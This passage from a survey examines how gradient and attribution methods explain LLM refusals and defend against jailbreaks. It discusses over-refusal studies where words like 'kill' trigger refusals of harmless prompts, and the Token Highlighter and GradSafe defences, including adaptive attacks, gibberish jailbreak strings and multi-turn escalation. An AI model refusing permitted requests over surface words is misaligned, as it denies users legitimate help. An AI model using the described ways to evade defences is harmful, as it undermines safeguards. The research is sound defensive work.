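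| Version of the question | IG score of the replaced word | Refusals in 20 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 12 |
| "kill" → "stop" | 2.6 | 1 |
| "process" → "thing" | −1.2 | 16 |
| "my" → "this" | 0 | 12 |

Replacing "kill" with "stop" keeps the request the same but cuts refusals from 12 to 1, which supports the score for "kill". Replacing "my" is a control that checks whether any small edit reduces refusals. The negative score for "process" suggests that the word makes refusal less likely, and refusals do rise from 12 to 16 when a vaguer word replaces it. But that rise could easily be chance, so more responses are needed to confirm it.

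The replacement has to preserve the prompt's meaning. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) swapped "kill" for "love" in an attribution test on five harmless prompts. That swap would turn the question above into a different and rather odd request, so a drop in refusals could come from the new meaning as much as from the missing word.

### What studies of over-refusal have found

Yuan and colleagues wrote 340 harmless and 240 unsafe prompts and marked the words in them that might cause a refusal. They then applied three attribution methods to Llama-3.1-8B and tested how well each found the marked words. Accuracy was 0.82 for SHAP, 0.76 for IG and 0.71 for masking one token at a time.

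These figures measure agreement with people's expectations, not faithfulness. The comparison doesn't include a fixed list of alarming words, which might do as well without using the model. The paper also doesn't specify the target or baseline for IG. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of the harmless prompts, so if the test covered only refusals, it used about 29 prompts, too few to separate 0.82 from 0.76 with any confidence.

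Yuan and colleagues used the words SHAP scored highest to reduce over-refusal in three ways: telling the model to ignore those words, rephrasing the prompt, and reducing attention on the words. All three raised compliance with harmless prompts on all four Llama models tested, but they also raised compliance with unsafe ones. With reduced attention, Llama-2-13B's compliance rose from 86.8% to 96.4% on harmless prompts and from 28.5% to 44.0% on unsafe ones. The study did not compare these words with randomly chosen ones, so the gains are weak evidence that SHAP found the words that trigger refusals.

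*EVOREFUSE* (2025) used gradient scores to explain refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. In a request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavor, the words "dangerous" and "explode" had notably high scores. Across the paper's harmless test prompts, words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" often had the highest scores. The paper concludes that the model relies on superficial cues and largely ignores context. The scores don't establish this, since the same words might also score highest in prompts that the model answers.

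The paper also misleadingly describes high gradient scores as the model "attending" to these words. Zhang and colleagues found that alarming words in Qwen3.5-4B received no more attention than their neutral counterparts. Direct attention to the word accounted for 1% of the shift along the refusal direction, while the feed-forward modules, mostly in later layers, accounted for 73%. A heatmap of attention weights could therefore miss the word that caused the refusal.

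Some triggers are ordinary phrases. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful examples from safety training, removed the explicitly harmful words, and treated the remaining phrasing as possible triggers. In the model's internal vectors, harmless requests it refused were closer to this phrasing than harmless requests it answered. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, deleting phrases such as "what steps" from 57 harmless prompts lowered refusals by 4 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, although the deletions also changed the requests. A test like Yuan and colleagues' would count a high score for such a phrase as an error unless annotators had marked the phrase.

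Zhang and colleagues also ran the replacement test on a large scale. They had appended 71,583 words, one at a time, to harmless prompts and measured each word's shift along the refusal direction. In about 250 harmless prompts per model, they swapped the word with the largest shift for a synonym with a small shift. Refusals fell by 5 to 29 percentage points across eight models, compared with 1 to 5 points when they replaced an unimportant word.

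Some of that fall probably came from changes in meaning. One independent language model rated only 33% of the main replacements as preserving the request, and a second rated 53% that way. For the control replacements, the figures were at least 81% and 95%. But when Zhang and colleagues kept only the replacements that both models rated as preserving the request, refusals still fell by 5 to 20 points, which is good evidence that single words affect refusals.

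The measured shifts were better for choosing which word to test than for predicting the size of its effect. The difference between the stored shifts of a word and its synonym had almost no correlation with the change in refusals, while the shift that the replacement caused in the prompt had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.80. A word's effect on a refusal therefore depends on the sentence around it, so a fixed list of trigger words can't replace testing the prompt.

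### Token Highlighter

*Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses gradient scores to defend a model against jailbreak prompts. Successful jailbreaks often lead a model to begin by agreeing to help, so the method computes the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed sentence of agreement. Each prompt token's score is the L2 norm of the gradient with respect to its embedding. The defence multiplies the embeddings of the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens by a factor β between 0 and 1, and the model then answers the altered prompt.

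They tested two models with 7 billion parameters, using six kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful requests. They also measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary requests over those of an older model. The results for Vicuna were:

| Defence | Jailbreak success rate | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.730 | 0.772 |
| Shrinking random tokens | 0.550 | 0.743 |
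| Token Highlighter | 0.142 | 0.698 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.408 | 0.738 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 0.132 | 0.301 |

Gradient Cuff detects jailbreaks using a loss function and its gradient, while Semantic Smoothing combines the responses to many summarised copies of the prompt. The paper's text gives a success rate of 0.243 for Gradient Cuff, but Gradient Cuff's results for the six kinds of jailbreak average 0.408.

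The comparison with random tokens is the best evidence for the scores, because both defences shrink token embeddings but choose different tokens. On LLaMA-2, the choice of tokens mattered much less. Jailbreaks succeeded in 69 of 600 attempts without a defence, 18 with random shrinking and 11 with Token Highlighter.

The defence is very sensitive to β. On Vicuna, raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the jailbreak success rate from 0.142 to 0.463. Hu and colleagues chose β for each model to balance safety and usefulness, apparently on the same tests they used to report results, so those results may be optimistic. The wording of the target mattered far less, as three phrases of agreement gave success rates of 0.142 to 0.145.

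The highlights are less convincing as explanations. In the published examples, they fell on parts of the jailbreak text, but in plain requests, harmful or harmless, they often fell on question words and punctuation. The method always marks a quarter of the tokens, so a highlight isn't evidence of an attack. Because the norm has no sign, a highlighted token may make the model less likely to agree.

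### GradSafe

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, detect unsafe prompts with gradients for the model's weights instead of its input embeddings. GradSafe gives one score per prompt and can't identify which words are responsible, so it isn't token attribution. It works as follows:

1. Pair two unsafe and two safe reference prompts with the response "Sure", and compute the gradient of the loss for every weight.
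2. Divide the weight matrices into rows and columns, and keep those whose gradients are similar for the unsafe prompts but different for the safe ones.
3. Compute the same gradients for a new prompt and average their similarity to the unsafe references.
4. Flag the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

The method relies on the idea that making a safety-trained model comply with an unsafe request would require changing the same weights each time. Xie and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2 7B on ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts, and XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts containing alarming words with unsafe ones. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that were flagged.

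| Detector | ToxicChat precision | ToxicChat recall | XSTest precision | XSTest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.856 | 0.950 |
| Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text | 0.744 | 0.396 | 0.813 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4 | 0.475 | 0.831 | 0.878 | 0.970 |

On XSTest, GradSafe missed 10 of the 200 unsafe prompts and flagged about 32 of the 250 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 13%. On ToxicChat, it missed a third of the unsafe prompts. These are strong results for a method that needs only four example prompts, but the 13% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if many users' harmless requests contained alarming words.

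Two further tests support the idea that GradSafe depends on safety training. The area under the precision–recall curve on XSTest was 0.936 for the chat version of Llama-2 but only 0.574 for the version without safety training. Random scores would get about 0.44. Pairing prompts with "I'm sorry" instead of "Sure" gave 0.914, but pairing them with "I" gave 0.687, which is also a reason to avoid "I" as an attribution target for refusals.

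Both defences were tested on models from 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to how they would perform on current ones.

### Strange strings, long conversations and adaptive opponents

Some jailbreaks contain strings of tokens that make no sense to a reader. Gradient scores may locate such a string. In three published examples, all the tokens Token Highlighter marked were inside one of these strings. But the tokens may work only in combination, so a better test is to remove the whole string and rerun the model. This shows whether the string matters, but doesn't explain why.

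Harm can also build up over several turns of a conversation in which no single message looks unsafe. Scores for the last message alone would miss this, so the attribution has to include earlier messages and the model's own replies. Context can also make a request acceptable. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, and many of the prompts were safe only because of the scenario described at the start. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of the first five prompts but only 56% of all 20. Yuan and colleagues suggest that small departures from the expected responses accumulated as the model's replies became part of the context.

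An opponent who knows how a defence works can look for prompts that evade it. Hu and colleagues tested two attacks adapted to Token Highlighter, which raised the attack success rate on Vicuna by 0.10 and 0.04. These increases are modest, but Hu and colleagues also designed the defence, and an independent team might find stronger attacks. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that publishing GradSafe could help people develop attacks against it, but they didn't test any. An opponent who can alter the model itself can also make its gradients misleading.

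A high score shows that a word influenced the output, not what the user intended. "Kill" could get the same score in a question from a programmer, a novelist or someone planning violence. The score also doesn't show that the model recognised a threat, since a superficial association with the word could also produce a high score. Attribution scores can help developers find the cause of a mistaken refusal, but they shouldn't be used as evidence of a user's motives.
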